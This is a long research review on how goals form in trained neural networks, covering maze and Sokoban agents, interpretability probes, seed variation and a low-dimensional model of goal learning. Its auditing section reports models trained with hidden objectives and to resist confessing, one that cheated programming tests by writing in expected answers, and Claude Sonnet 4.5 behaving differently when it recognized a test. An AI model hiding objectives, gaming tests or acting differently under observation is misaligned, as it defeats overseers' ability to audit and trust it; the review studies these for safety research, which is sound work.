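The account also let the researchers predict new behaviour. The activity along a path does not reflect its length, even though the agent's reward falls by 0.1 with every step. Short routes usually win only because they link box and target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent also solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. No one could have predicted either result from the training reward alone.

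Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence that it plans is very strong, but whether it optimizes anything depends more on how "optimize" is defined. The 2024 paper used "search" only for comparing several plans and picking the one with the highest value, and tentatively concluded that the network doesn't do this. The 2025 paper describes the path activity as a rough kind of value that omits a penalty included in the reward. The network learned nearly the goal its designers intended, so the Sokoban studies don't test whether these methods would expose a wrong one.

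Similar probes work on at least one agent built from a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers decoded the agent's position, the location of its goal and several planned moves from its activations. The activations held more information about the long-range plan before the model reasoned in words, and more about the next action afterwards.

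### Searching for planted goals

In mazes and Sokoban, researchers knew which goals to look for. In an audit, one group trains a language model to have a hidden objective, and other people try to discover it without being told what it is. In a 2025 exercise led by Samuel Marks, three of four teams discovered that a model's hidden objective was to exploit its reward. But human auditors can't repeat a search once they know the answer, and four teams are too few to show which tools helped.

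In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Each behaviour had four versions, two trained on example conversations and two on documents that described the behaviour. One version in each pair got milder training against confessing, and the other got stronger training that also penalized confessions. In each run, the agent questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The team ran each combination of model and tools 16 times.

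With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model. It used a second AI model to write many plain-text openings, outside the chat format, and showed the agent how the target model continued them. The next two best tools also used only text.

Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Steering models towards honesty was the worst tool, with a success rate of 22.3% overall, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and sent the agent after false leads.

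Internal evidence can help the agent, but the agent does not always use it well. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder found features for AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. Two of the text-only tools did better, each succeeding in 15 of 16 runs. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder found an excellent clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

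The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of such clues. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit. They planted each behaviour with a short, narrow round of extra training, which tends to leave clear traces. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be more diffuse.

Other audits got clearer results, but on easier tests. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models from two families to promote a fictional dessert brand, argue for Ptolemy's epicycles or slip in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They subtracted the part of the activations explained by features shared with other models, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the rest. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. However,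 the ranking compared text with and without the objective, so the researchers already had examples of the behaviour.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a different tool, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. The tool could extract secrets that other researchers had trained models to keep, although it had been trained only on simple tasks. In AuditBench, it was one of the two most useful tools that used the model's internals. But Barez and colleagues cite later work in which such oracles gave auditing agents no clear benefit.

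Researchers did not trace how a represented goal determined the model's words in any of these audits. They found features for a topic, but the investigator had to read the model's answers to learn what it did with that topic. That is enough to predict how the model will reply to new questions on the topic, but it is much less than the Sokoban researchers could explain.

### Incomplete explanations

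In their review, Barez and colleagues write that many researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

Their main concern is false confidence. A circuit may be enough to explain a behaviour on the test examples while a backup pathway handles other inputs. If a team examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no sign of deception, deception could still be in the other 70%, and nobody can yet measure those percentages. Careful explanations can also turn out to be wrong or partial. In 2023, researchers published a detailed account of how small networks learn a family of algebra problems. Others replaced it with a new account in 2024, and a third group showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

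A sparse autoencoder can rebuild a network's activations accurately without using the features that the network uses. Its features can also change when researchers retrain it from a different random start. When researchers compare a model before and after extra training, a feature that has only changed direction can look like a new one, which could easily mislead an auditor looking for a newly acquired goal.

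The computation required is another obstacle. Training one detailed kind of replacement model, which researchers use to trace circuits, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a language model with 9 billion weights, and the largest models are far bigger.

Agents that act over many steps are even harder to study, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026). Most circuit studies assume that a few components at a single moment account for a behaviour. But an agent's input grows with every action, so the relevant activations keep changing, and a decision may build up over several steps. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text may also miss features for functions such as tracking a goal. These difficulties affect the search for goals because a goal usually becomes apparent over a sequence of actions.

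Researchers disagree about how to respond. The *pragmatic* camp, which includes Neel Nanda, works on tasks that can be tested on current models and uses whatever method works. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognized a test, and suppressed that recognition with a steering direction. This made the test fairer, although nobody had fully explained the mechanism. The *ambitious* camp, represented by Leo Gao, wants a complete account of how a model computes its answers, because only that could rule out a hidden goal.

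Both camps have a point, but about different claims. A partial explanation can be enough to show that a network pursues some goal, as it was for the mouse and its cheese, but showing that it pursues *no other* goal would require a nearly complete one. Mini and colleagues knew they hadn't found every cheese-tracking mechanism in a network of 3.5 million weights. A complete explanation of models thousands of times larger seems a long way off, and for now the text-only tools that did best in AuditBench are the better choice.

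### From one network to the next

All these explanations start from a finished network. They can forecast what another network will learn only if training builds the same mechanism again.

Networks trained from different random starts sometimes develop the same mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed one Sokoban network in detail, then found the same kinds of plan channels, path-extending weights and competition between routes in four others trained from different random starts. Barez and colleagues report that internal representations in language models also tend to form in similar ways and at similar times across random starts, though some runs differ substantially. Even within a single run, the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists, so it is safer to forecast the algorithm than to forecast which components will carry it out.

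But repeated runs of one setup show only what that setup tends to produce. A designer who changes the share of mazes with the cheese in the corner can't assume the mechanism from the old mix will reappear. Someone would have to train networks on several mixes to see how the mechanism changes.

One reply is that researchers can examine a network during training by saving copies of it, called *checkpoints*. Bush and colleagues examined a checkpoint for every million moves of experience, up to 50 million. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once its plans had become readable. In some language models, internal structure has appeared before the ability it supports. For example, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, and recall improved rapidly afterwards. If goals develop in the same way, a developer might see one forming in time to change the training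 data.

Barez and colleagues point out that in nearly all such studies so far, researchers first analysed the finished mechanism and then searched earlier checkpoints for signs of it. For a goal that nobody has seen before, they wouldn't know which signs to look for. Features also shift during training, so a probe fitted at one checkpoint works less well at another.

There is also a limit on how early a checkpoint could reveal the goal. Researchers have restarted training several times from the same checkpoint, changing only the random noise. Copies from early checkpoints could end up in separate low-loss regions, while copies from later ones tended to reach solutions connected by a straight path of low loss. The same experiment with mice would show when their goal is settled. If copies of one early mouse checkpoint learn to seek different things, even a perfect reading of that checkpoint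 could give only the probability of each goal.

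## Is a learned goal a macroscopic variable?

A learned goal resembles a macroscopic variable when researchers want to describe or change an agent, but much less when they want to forecast what training will produce. Aggregate theory deals only in summary quantities, such as pressure, so theorists can hope to find a law for a goal if it is that kind of quantity. Someone has to examine the particular network if the goal depends on its details.

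### Four tests

Pressure has four useful properties, and each suggests a test for goals.

*Compression* means that a few numbers summarize the system. Pressure, volume and temperature summarize the state of more than 10²² molecules, and a goal would have to summarize an agent's choices across many situations. *Closure* means that those numbers and the outside conditions determine how the numbers will change. For example, halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure, which can be predicted without measuring anything else. Likewise, the strength of a mouse's preference for cheese over the corner and the training setup would have to determine its preference after another thousand episodes.

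*Robustness* means that systems prepared in the same way end up alike. Two litres of air with the same temperature and density have the same pressure. Similarly, two mice whose training differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples, would have to learn the same goal. *Intervention* means that changing the variable has the predicted effect. Raising the pressure in a cylinder pushes the piston harder, and strengthening a mouse's preference for cheese would have to make it go to the cheese more often.

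### Describing agents by their aims

People constantly predict animals and one another from what they want, which is good evidence that goals can compress the details of a system. Someone who sees a dog near unattended food can guess what will happen without knowing anything about its neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. It treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, whereas the *physical stance* works from the behaviour of the system's parts. In Dennett's view, a system has goals to the extent that the intentional stance helps to predict it.

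In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimizes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from behaviour alone. Langosco and colleagues compared explanations of an agent's path in a similar way.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a candidate goal improves predictions. They imagine an agent that pursues the goal with reliability β, where β = 0 means choosing at random. For a single choice D among k options, their measure is

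$$\mathrm{MEG}=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\beta(D)\big]-\log\frac{1}{k},$$

where π_β(D) is the probability that the imagined agent would make the choice the real agent made. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting imagined agent does the same, and the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have the maximum goal-directedness, 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because the cheese's position predicts its moves equally well.

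The same calculation shows how training can hide a goal. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for seeking cheese and 0.69 for seeking the left side. If the cheese is on each side half the time, the score for cheese falls to zero and the score for the left side stays at 0.69. The mouse is the same in both cases, so the change comes from the situations in which it was measured. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a true goal might be one that keeps predicting behaviour when researchers intervene on the environment.

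The choice of candidate goals also needs care. Any agent that never acts at random gets a perfect score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, but that goal doesn't summarize its behavior. Making a goal easier can also lower the agent's score for it. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the agent's score for reaching the target fell because more policies could reach it by luck. The agent still scored highly for a narrower goal it hadn't been given, because it always went to the nearest target squares.

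Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it would still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later. In their view, such a measure reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. Others reach similar conclusions but keep the approach. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats even thermostats as if they were agents, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) argues that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many different ways.

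A goal can compress an agent's behaviour without being the only correct description of it, because compression requires only a good fit. How finely to specify the goal is a more serious problem. A designer can use either of two descriptions that agree in every maze the designer cares about. But designers most want to know an agent's goal for situations they haven't thought of, where the descriptions may disagree. For example, Langosco and colleagues' agent cared more about colour than shape, which could not be predicted from the description "reach the yellow line".

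A goal can also compress behaviour only partly. For instance, when Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict their mouse's choices, they were only 11 percentage points more accurate than if they had always guessed "cheese".

Language models are harder than animals to describe by their aims. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and work out its beliefs from its actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with a language model both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, so many combinations fit the same behaviour. When a model contradicts itself in conversation, it is also hard to tell which statement it would act on. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that an agent that keeps failing at a task may lack the skill instead of the goal.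 Still, in emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways, which suggests that a single variable may sometimes summarize much of a model's behaviour.

### Same training, different seeds

The case for robustness starts with evidence, reviewed by Simon and colleagues, that networks with different random starts, widths and even architectures develop similar internal representations. Networks trained on different tasks also develop similar representations, as do image and text models to some extent, and the similarity grows as models get larger and better. Networks can also behave similarly. For example, image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures when started from the same random noise.

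Physicists call this kind of agreement *universality*, meaning that systems that differ in detail share the same large-scale behaviour. They explain it with renormalization, a method for finding which details still matter at larger scales. In networks, the agreement may come from structure in the data that every network must capture to perform well. Simon and colleagues add that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

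Mice with exactly the same features could still have different goals, because different detectors could control their behavior. To test robustness, researchers have to train many copies and put them in situations where the possible rules would lead to different behavior.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the examples. On new examples like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

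The copies that did worst treated sentences made of the same words as equivalent, a shortcut that had usually worked in training. The copies agreed quite closely on most other kinds of test sentence, so robustness depended on which kind McCoy and colleagues tested. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers found the copies that used syntax and those that used the shortcut in separate low-loss regions.

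D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in image recognition, medical imaging and other applications. For example, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did not predict its score on pixelated ones.

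They argue that if the training data alone caused a failure, identically trained copies should fail in the same way, and that when copies fail differently, the training setup does not determine the outcome. The same reasoning applies to goals. If a hundred identically trained mice all go to the corner, the designer should look for the cause in the mazes, the reward or the architecture. If only half of them do, the setup does not determine which goal is learned, and a theory based only on the setup can at best give the probability of each goal.

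A single training run can't establish what a reward teaches, because the result can change with the random seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each, and measures how much behaviour depended on reasoning. The effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the accuracy reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the faithfulness reward. One accuracy run therefore had the opposite sign from the other two, though three seeds are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

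Some properties of training vary less. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 new training runs of Pythia, a family of small language models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes. The course of training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers. An aggregate theory needs this kind of robustness, but a goal may depend on something much smaller than the overall course of training.

### Gas and glass

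To illustrate the problem, a commenter on *Quick paper review* contrasted the behavior of gases with fracture strength. Almost anything can behave like a gas under the right conditions, and the details of its molecules hardly matter, but fracture strength can depend heavily on the particular specimen. A glass rod usually breaks at its worst crack, and making that crack four times as long roughly halves the stress needed to break it. Two rods with the same density and stiffness can therefore break under very different loads. The commenter suspected that the properties of neural networks lie on a spectrum between these extremes.

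A goal could resemble fracture strength if it depends on a small or rarely active part of the network. Suppose a hidden goal changes a model's behaviour on one input in 10,000 and raises the loss there by 1. The average loss then rises by only 0.0001, so someone looking at the average could easily miss the change. Small parts can also have large effects, as when Mini and colleagues redirected their mouse by changing a single activation.

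*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports this view with Pythia models trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes. Some abilities appeared suddenly when a model learned a few key *attention patterns*, which determine which earlier words the model draws on. The timing varied randomly between runs, and the overall loss fell smoothly throughout. The paper studies abilities, and nobody has shown that models' goals depend on equally few components.

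D'Amour and colleagues calculated a case in which very wide networks do not average such differences away. They studied a network with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer, and let the number of neurons and the number of training examples grow towards infinity together. In this limit, any two such networks have the same error on familiar data, but the functions they compute differ about as much as that error allows. For each network, there is a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error and barely affects another network.

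This argument is strong against inferring a goal from the loss, but weaker against aggregate theory in general, because a theory can use other summary quantities. For example, engineers cannot tell from a rod's density when it will break, but they can estimate the odds of failure by measuring how crack lengths vary. The difficulty is finding a quantity in a network that predicts the learned goal the way crack lengths predict failure.

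### What determines the next change

A summary that describes the present accurately may still not be enough to predict the future. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. This rate is 0.3 per day if β is 0.4 per day and D is 10 days, and also if β is 1.3 per day and D is 1 day. The two epidemics have the same early case counts, but in the standard model about 40% of the population is infected at the peak of the first and about 3% at the peak of the second. The growth rate fails the closure test because what happens next depends on β and D separately.

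Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a similar failure in networks. They trained 278 small transformers, differing only in seed, on statements about 5,175 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks saw each city only as a string of characters, so they had to work out its position from the statements. Yang and Park then trained every network on a new task, calculating angles between lines connecting cities. The four cities in each training problem were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test problems mixed the two groups.

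After the first stage, the losses of all 278 networks lay within 5% of one another. Accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 2 of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized well, so choosing networks by their loss would hardly have helped. The second-stage seed usually mattered much less than the first-stage seed. The loss is therefore not a closed variable here, because two networks with nearly the same loss can respond very differently to the same further training.

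Behaviour on familiar text was not enough either. Yang and Park trained two poor networks to imitate the outputs of one of the best networks, the teacher. The poor networks' outputs became more like the teacher's, but their accuracy on the mixed problems stayed at the level of the worst networks. When Yang and Park instead trained them to match the teacher's internal representation of the cities, accuracy rose to 27% and 28%. They repeated this with one poor network and 274 different teachers, and the poor network tended to do better when its teacher generalized better.

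These results help with the intervention test, because changing the representation moved the outcome partway in the expected direction. Giving a network the cities' true coordinates throughout training worked much better. In a separate version of the experiment, this raised accuracy from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates did not help. In Sokoban agents, too, interventions worked best on information the network relied on.

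The results are less encouraging for closure. They imply a forecast needs some information about the representation, but Yang and Park couldn't find a summary of it that reliably predicted generalization. Simple measures of its geometry barely helped. Their best method, a probe applied before the second stage, put only 7 of the 15 good networks in its top tenth. A small set of closed variables may exist, but nobody has identified it.

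Their work measures a skill, and a goal might behave differently. But they found similar variation in Pythia models, whose training had looked consistent. After the same extra training on facts about invented people and places, ten copies of a 410-million-weight model each answered between 30% and 54% of questions that required combining two facts.

### The magnet

A magnet lies between the gas and the glass rod. In the simplest model, each atom points either up (+1) or down (−1), and the *magnetization* m is the average over all the atoms. Each atom tends to line up with the others, while heat disturbs it. The balance between the two gives

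$$m=\tanh\!\left(\frac{m+h}{T}\right),$$

where T is the temperature as a fraction of a critical value, h is the strength of any outside magnetic field in suitable units, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Without an outside field, a magnet above the critical temperature has m = 0. At T = 0.8, there are two stable solutions, m = 0.71 and m = −0.71. Physicists call m an *order parameter*, a macroscopic variable whose change marks a transition between two kinds of collective behaviour.

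The equation fixes the size of the magnetization but not its direction. If 10²² atoms point up or down at random, chance leaves an imbalance of about one part in a hundred billion. As the magnet cools below the critical temperature, the atoms align with the slight majority until most of them point the same way. The direction is then easy to measure with a compass, but predicting it before the magnet cooled would have required measuring the almost undetectable initial imbalance.

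A learned goal could work the same way. It would be easy to describe once formed, and changing it would change behaviour, but two runs of the same training could end up with opposite goals. Theorists could still predict the probability of each goal. Suppose the chance imbalance follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a weak outside field adds a steady push b towards "up". The probability of the "up" outcome is then 50% if b = 0, about 84% if b = σ and about 98% if b = 2σ. In the mouse's case, the mix of mazes would play the role of b.

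*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this picture. The researchers trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit every question in training. The correct one moves the main verb's auxiliary, and a simpler one uses word order, for instance by moving the first auxiliary. The rules give different results for "The dog that can bark will run", where the simpler rule would wrongly move "can". Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other but did not determine which to use for questions.

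When 10% of these other sentences favoured the correct rule, the 80 seeds split into two groups, one scoring 0% on sentences that separated the rules and the other scoring 80% to 100%. Raising this share made networks more likely to learn the correct rule, but some still learned the other rule even at 100%. In a related setup, the training losses of 80 seeds formed a single smooth cluster with no sign of the split. An average over seeds would also have been misleading, since hardly any network behaved like it.

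Size had different effects in different tasks. With 90% of the sentences favouring the correct rule, most three-layer networks scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer networks mostly scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Zhao and colleagues also partly reset two language models and retrained each 80 times on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. Some copies of the smaller model learned the answer format and others didn't, while all copies of the larger one learned it. The larger networks probably split between the two question rules because both rules did equally well in training, whereas training rewarded the answer format directly. If so, making a network larger would help it learn its task reliably, but wouldn't necessarily settle which of two equally successful goals it learns.

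The comparison with a magnet also suggests that timing matters. Near the critical temperature, a weak field can set the direction of magnetization, but reversing a magnet that has already cooled takes a much stronger one. Yang and Park saw something similar when they trained networks on data that never related the Americas to the rest of the world. These networks did not form a usable joint map when given the missing relations later, although networks that had the relations from the start could. If goals behave the same way, changing the mix of mazes would influence the learned goal most easily early in training.

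Researchers could test which comparison fits by training a hundred mice that differ only in their random seeds and recording how often each goes to the cheese. If goals are like gas pressure, the results should form one narrow cluster. If they are like fracture strength, the results should scatter widely, with no simple measurement that explains the scatter. If they are like magnetization, the results should form a few distinct clusters, and the share of mice in each should shift steadily as the mix of mazes changes. Zhao and colleagues' results look like magnetization. Yang and Park's look more like fracture strength, with most networks near the bottom and a few spread out above them.

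An adequate test of predictions about learned goals needs many training setups as well as many seeds. Brown and Young trained agents with more than 100 setups and tested each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. With data on that scale, researchers can check whether a low-dimensional model of learning, such as latent policy gradients, correctly predicts how likely each goal is to be learned.

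## How well does a low-dimensional model predict goals in small trained agents?

A low-dimensional model can predict which of two objects a small maze agent prefers in 79% to 88% of cases, depending on how one counts. It needs the agent's training history and 57 parameters fitted to the behaviour of similar agents. Brown and Young presented this model, called *latent policy gradients*, in May 2026, along with the experiments they used to build and test it.

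### The agents and their tests

The mazes are 8 × 8 grids in which each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. A coloured shape, such as a red cross, lies on a random free square. The episode ends when the agent reaches the shape, which gives a reward of 1, or after 200 steps. Each step that doesn't reach the shape gives a reward of −0.1. The agent's moves come from a convolutional network with 4.8 million weights, which takes an image of the maze as input.

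Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 goals, which combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 two-stage agents. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each fill a single colour channel of the image, so the results for blue should mirror those for red. Another 190 agents trained at some point with a *distractor*, a second object that earned no reward. That made 298 agents, each trained for 3 million steps per stage.

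Each test maze held two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. Some objects had a new colour (green) or a new shape (circle or hollow diamond) that no agent had been trained to pursue. Every agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs, for a total of more than 8 million episodes across all agents.

### Are the preferences coherent?

Most of these choices did not affect reward during training, so the agents could have chosen erratically. Brown and Young tested whether one score per object could explain an agent's choices. They used the Elo system for rating chess players, in which the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between their scores. This assumption is demanding because an agent that picks A over B with odds of 2 to 1, and B over C with odds of 3 to 1, must pick A over C with odds of 6 to 1.

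Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. So 24 scores summarize an agent's 276 sets of choices quite well.

The scores are averages over many mazes. In any single maze, distance may still sway an agent, as it did Mini and colleagues' mouse. Some choices are also accidents. In a similar 5 × 5 maze, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent heading for its goal stepped on an invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

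### Old values and new ones

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. But colour sometimes had more influence than shape. An agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds, although one trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things.

Values learned in the first stage of training often persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Agents trained on more features pursued more kinds of object.

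When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the shared feature and taught the agent little about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Brown and Young compare this effect to gradient starvation, where one learned feature slows the learning of another. As a result, the order of the stages mattered when the goals shared a feature but had no strong effect when they shared none.

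### Ten numbers in place of 4.8 million

Latent policy gradients ignores the network and simulates training on ten *latent* variables, so called because nobody observes them directly. There is one for each of the four colours and six shapes, collected in a list w. Another list, φ, describes an object by putting a 1 next to each feature it has and a 0 next to the rest. The object's value is

$$v=\boldsymbol\phi\cdot S\boldsymbol w ,$$

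where S, the *saliency matrix*, is a 10 × 10 table that sets how readily the agent comes to value each feature and how training on one feature affects another. If S is the identity matrix, each feature's value is just its number in w, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape.

The value of reaching neither object is fixed at zero. An agent that faces objects a and b then reaches a first with probability

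$$P(a)=\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1}.$$

Training on a single goal follows the same rule with one object, so the agent reaches the goal with probability p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). The simulation changes w by small steps in the direction that most increases

$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The first term stands for reward. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The slope of J is

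$$\nabla_{\boldsymbol w} J=(1-\tau v)\,p(1-p)\,S^{\top}\boldsymbol\phi ,$$

and it vanishes when v = 1/τ. Training therefore pushes the goal's value towards 1/τ and stops there. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a target value of about 1.43. An agent with that value would reach a lone goal 81% of the time.

Every step points in the same direction, Sᵀφ, so the end point is easy to calculate. If w₀ is the starting point and v₀ the goal's value there,

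$$\boldsymbol w=\boldsymbol w_0+\frac{1/\tau-v_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\boldsymbol\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\boldsymbol\phi .$$

All the settings of w that give the goal its target value form a *hyperplane*, the equivalent of a flat surface in ten dimensions. The formula projects w onto this hyperplane, moving it to the nearest point. A second stage of training projects the result onto the second goal's hyperplane. When the maze contains a distractor, the steps also lower the value of the distractor's features.

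### A red cross, then a black cross

Suppose S is the identity, every value starts at zero and the target value is 3. Training on a red cross has to add 3 in total, and the smallest change that does this splits it equally, giving red and cross 1.5 each.

Suppose the agent is next trained on a black cross. It already values this object at 1.5 because it values crosses, so only 1.5 is missing. Splitting this equally between the two features raises cross to 2.25 and black to 0.75. Red stays at 1.5 because no red object appeared in this stage.

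If the agent then has to choose between a red object and a black one, both of a shape it has no feelings about, the difference in value is 0.75. It prefers the red object with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.75}}\approx 0.68 .$$

If we count episodes in which the agent reaches neither, the probabilities are 59% for red, 28% for black and 13% for neither. A red cross and a black cross also differ by 0.75. So the model predicts that this agent would choose its old goal over the one it was just trained on about two times out of three.

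The example reproduces the main findings. Red's value persists because nothing in the second stage changes it. Black gains half the value it would have gained in a first stage, because the cross already supplied half the target. If the agent trained on the black cross first, black would end at 1.5 and red at 0.75. But if the second goal were a black ring, which shares no features with a red cross, all four features would end at 1.5 in either order.

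Animals show a similar effect, called *blocking*. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking with a model in which learning depends on the gap between what happens and what all the signals together predict. That model inspired Brown and Young's, in which the gap is 1/τ − v₀.

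### Some features count for more

With the fitted S, features no longer share the target equally. The table SSᵀ measures how strongly training on one feature raises the value of another, and its diagonal gives each feature's own strength. Cross is strongest at 8.88, followed by ring (6.14), plus (6.12), blue (4.84), red (4.52), diamond (3.50) and black (1.59).

These strengths account for the two agents' different preferences. Starting from zero with a target of 3, training on a red cross would give cross 2.02 and red 0.98, after a small correction for their effect on each other. Training on a red diamond would give diamond only 1.33 and red 1.67. Brown and Young fitted S to these agents, among others, so the match shows that the model is consistent with the data, but it isn't an independent prediction.

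### How good are the predictions?

Brown and Young scored the model by its average Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero is a perfect score. They compared it with four altered versions. The first leaves out the order of the stages, the second adds a value for each combination of features, the third removes the influence of one feature on another, and the fourth uses only the last stage.

| Model | Fitted numbers | Fit to all agents | Held-out training histories | Fit to one stage, tested on two | Fit without distractors, tested with them |
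|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 57 | 0.1513 | 0.1532 | 0.1851 | 0.1535 |
| Ignores order | 57 | 0.1534 | 0.1554 | 0.2018 | 0.1577 |
| Combinations of features | 67 | 0.1605 | 0.1637 | 0.2009 | 0.1653 |
| No influence between features | 12 | 0.1765 | 0.1786 | 0.2069 | 0.1762 |
| Last stage only | 57 | 0.2041 | 0.2073 | 0.2644 | 0.1900 |
| Equal probabilities | 0 | 0.3679 | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | 0.3656 |
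| Best possible with one value per feature | 2,980 | 0.1247 | – | – | – |
| Best possible with one value per object | 7,152 | 0.0921 | – | – | – |

The last two rows are limits, not competing forecasts. Brown and Young obtained them by fitting values directly to each agent's choices, without using its training history. The model closes 89% of the gap between assigning equal probabilities and the best result possible with one value per feature.

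The low-dimensional model did only slightly worse on training histories it had not been fitted to. Brown and Young held out a quarter of the histories at a time, and these were similar to the rest. Predicting two-stage agents from one-stage agents is harder, because the fitting data don't show how a second stage changes an agent. On that test, the model's loss was about half that of assigning equal probabilities, and much lower than that of the version that used only the last stage.

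The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of cases when scored on all three outcomes. When Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, accuracy fell to 79.03%. This lower figure is the fairer one to compare with the Elo scores' 89.73%, which also concerns two objects at a time. On the same measure, a version that used only the last stage got 71.69%, so including the earlier stage adds about seven percentage points. Both of the model's figures come from the fit to all agents, but its small loss on held-out histories suggests that its accuracy there would not be much lower.

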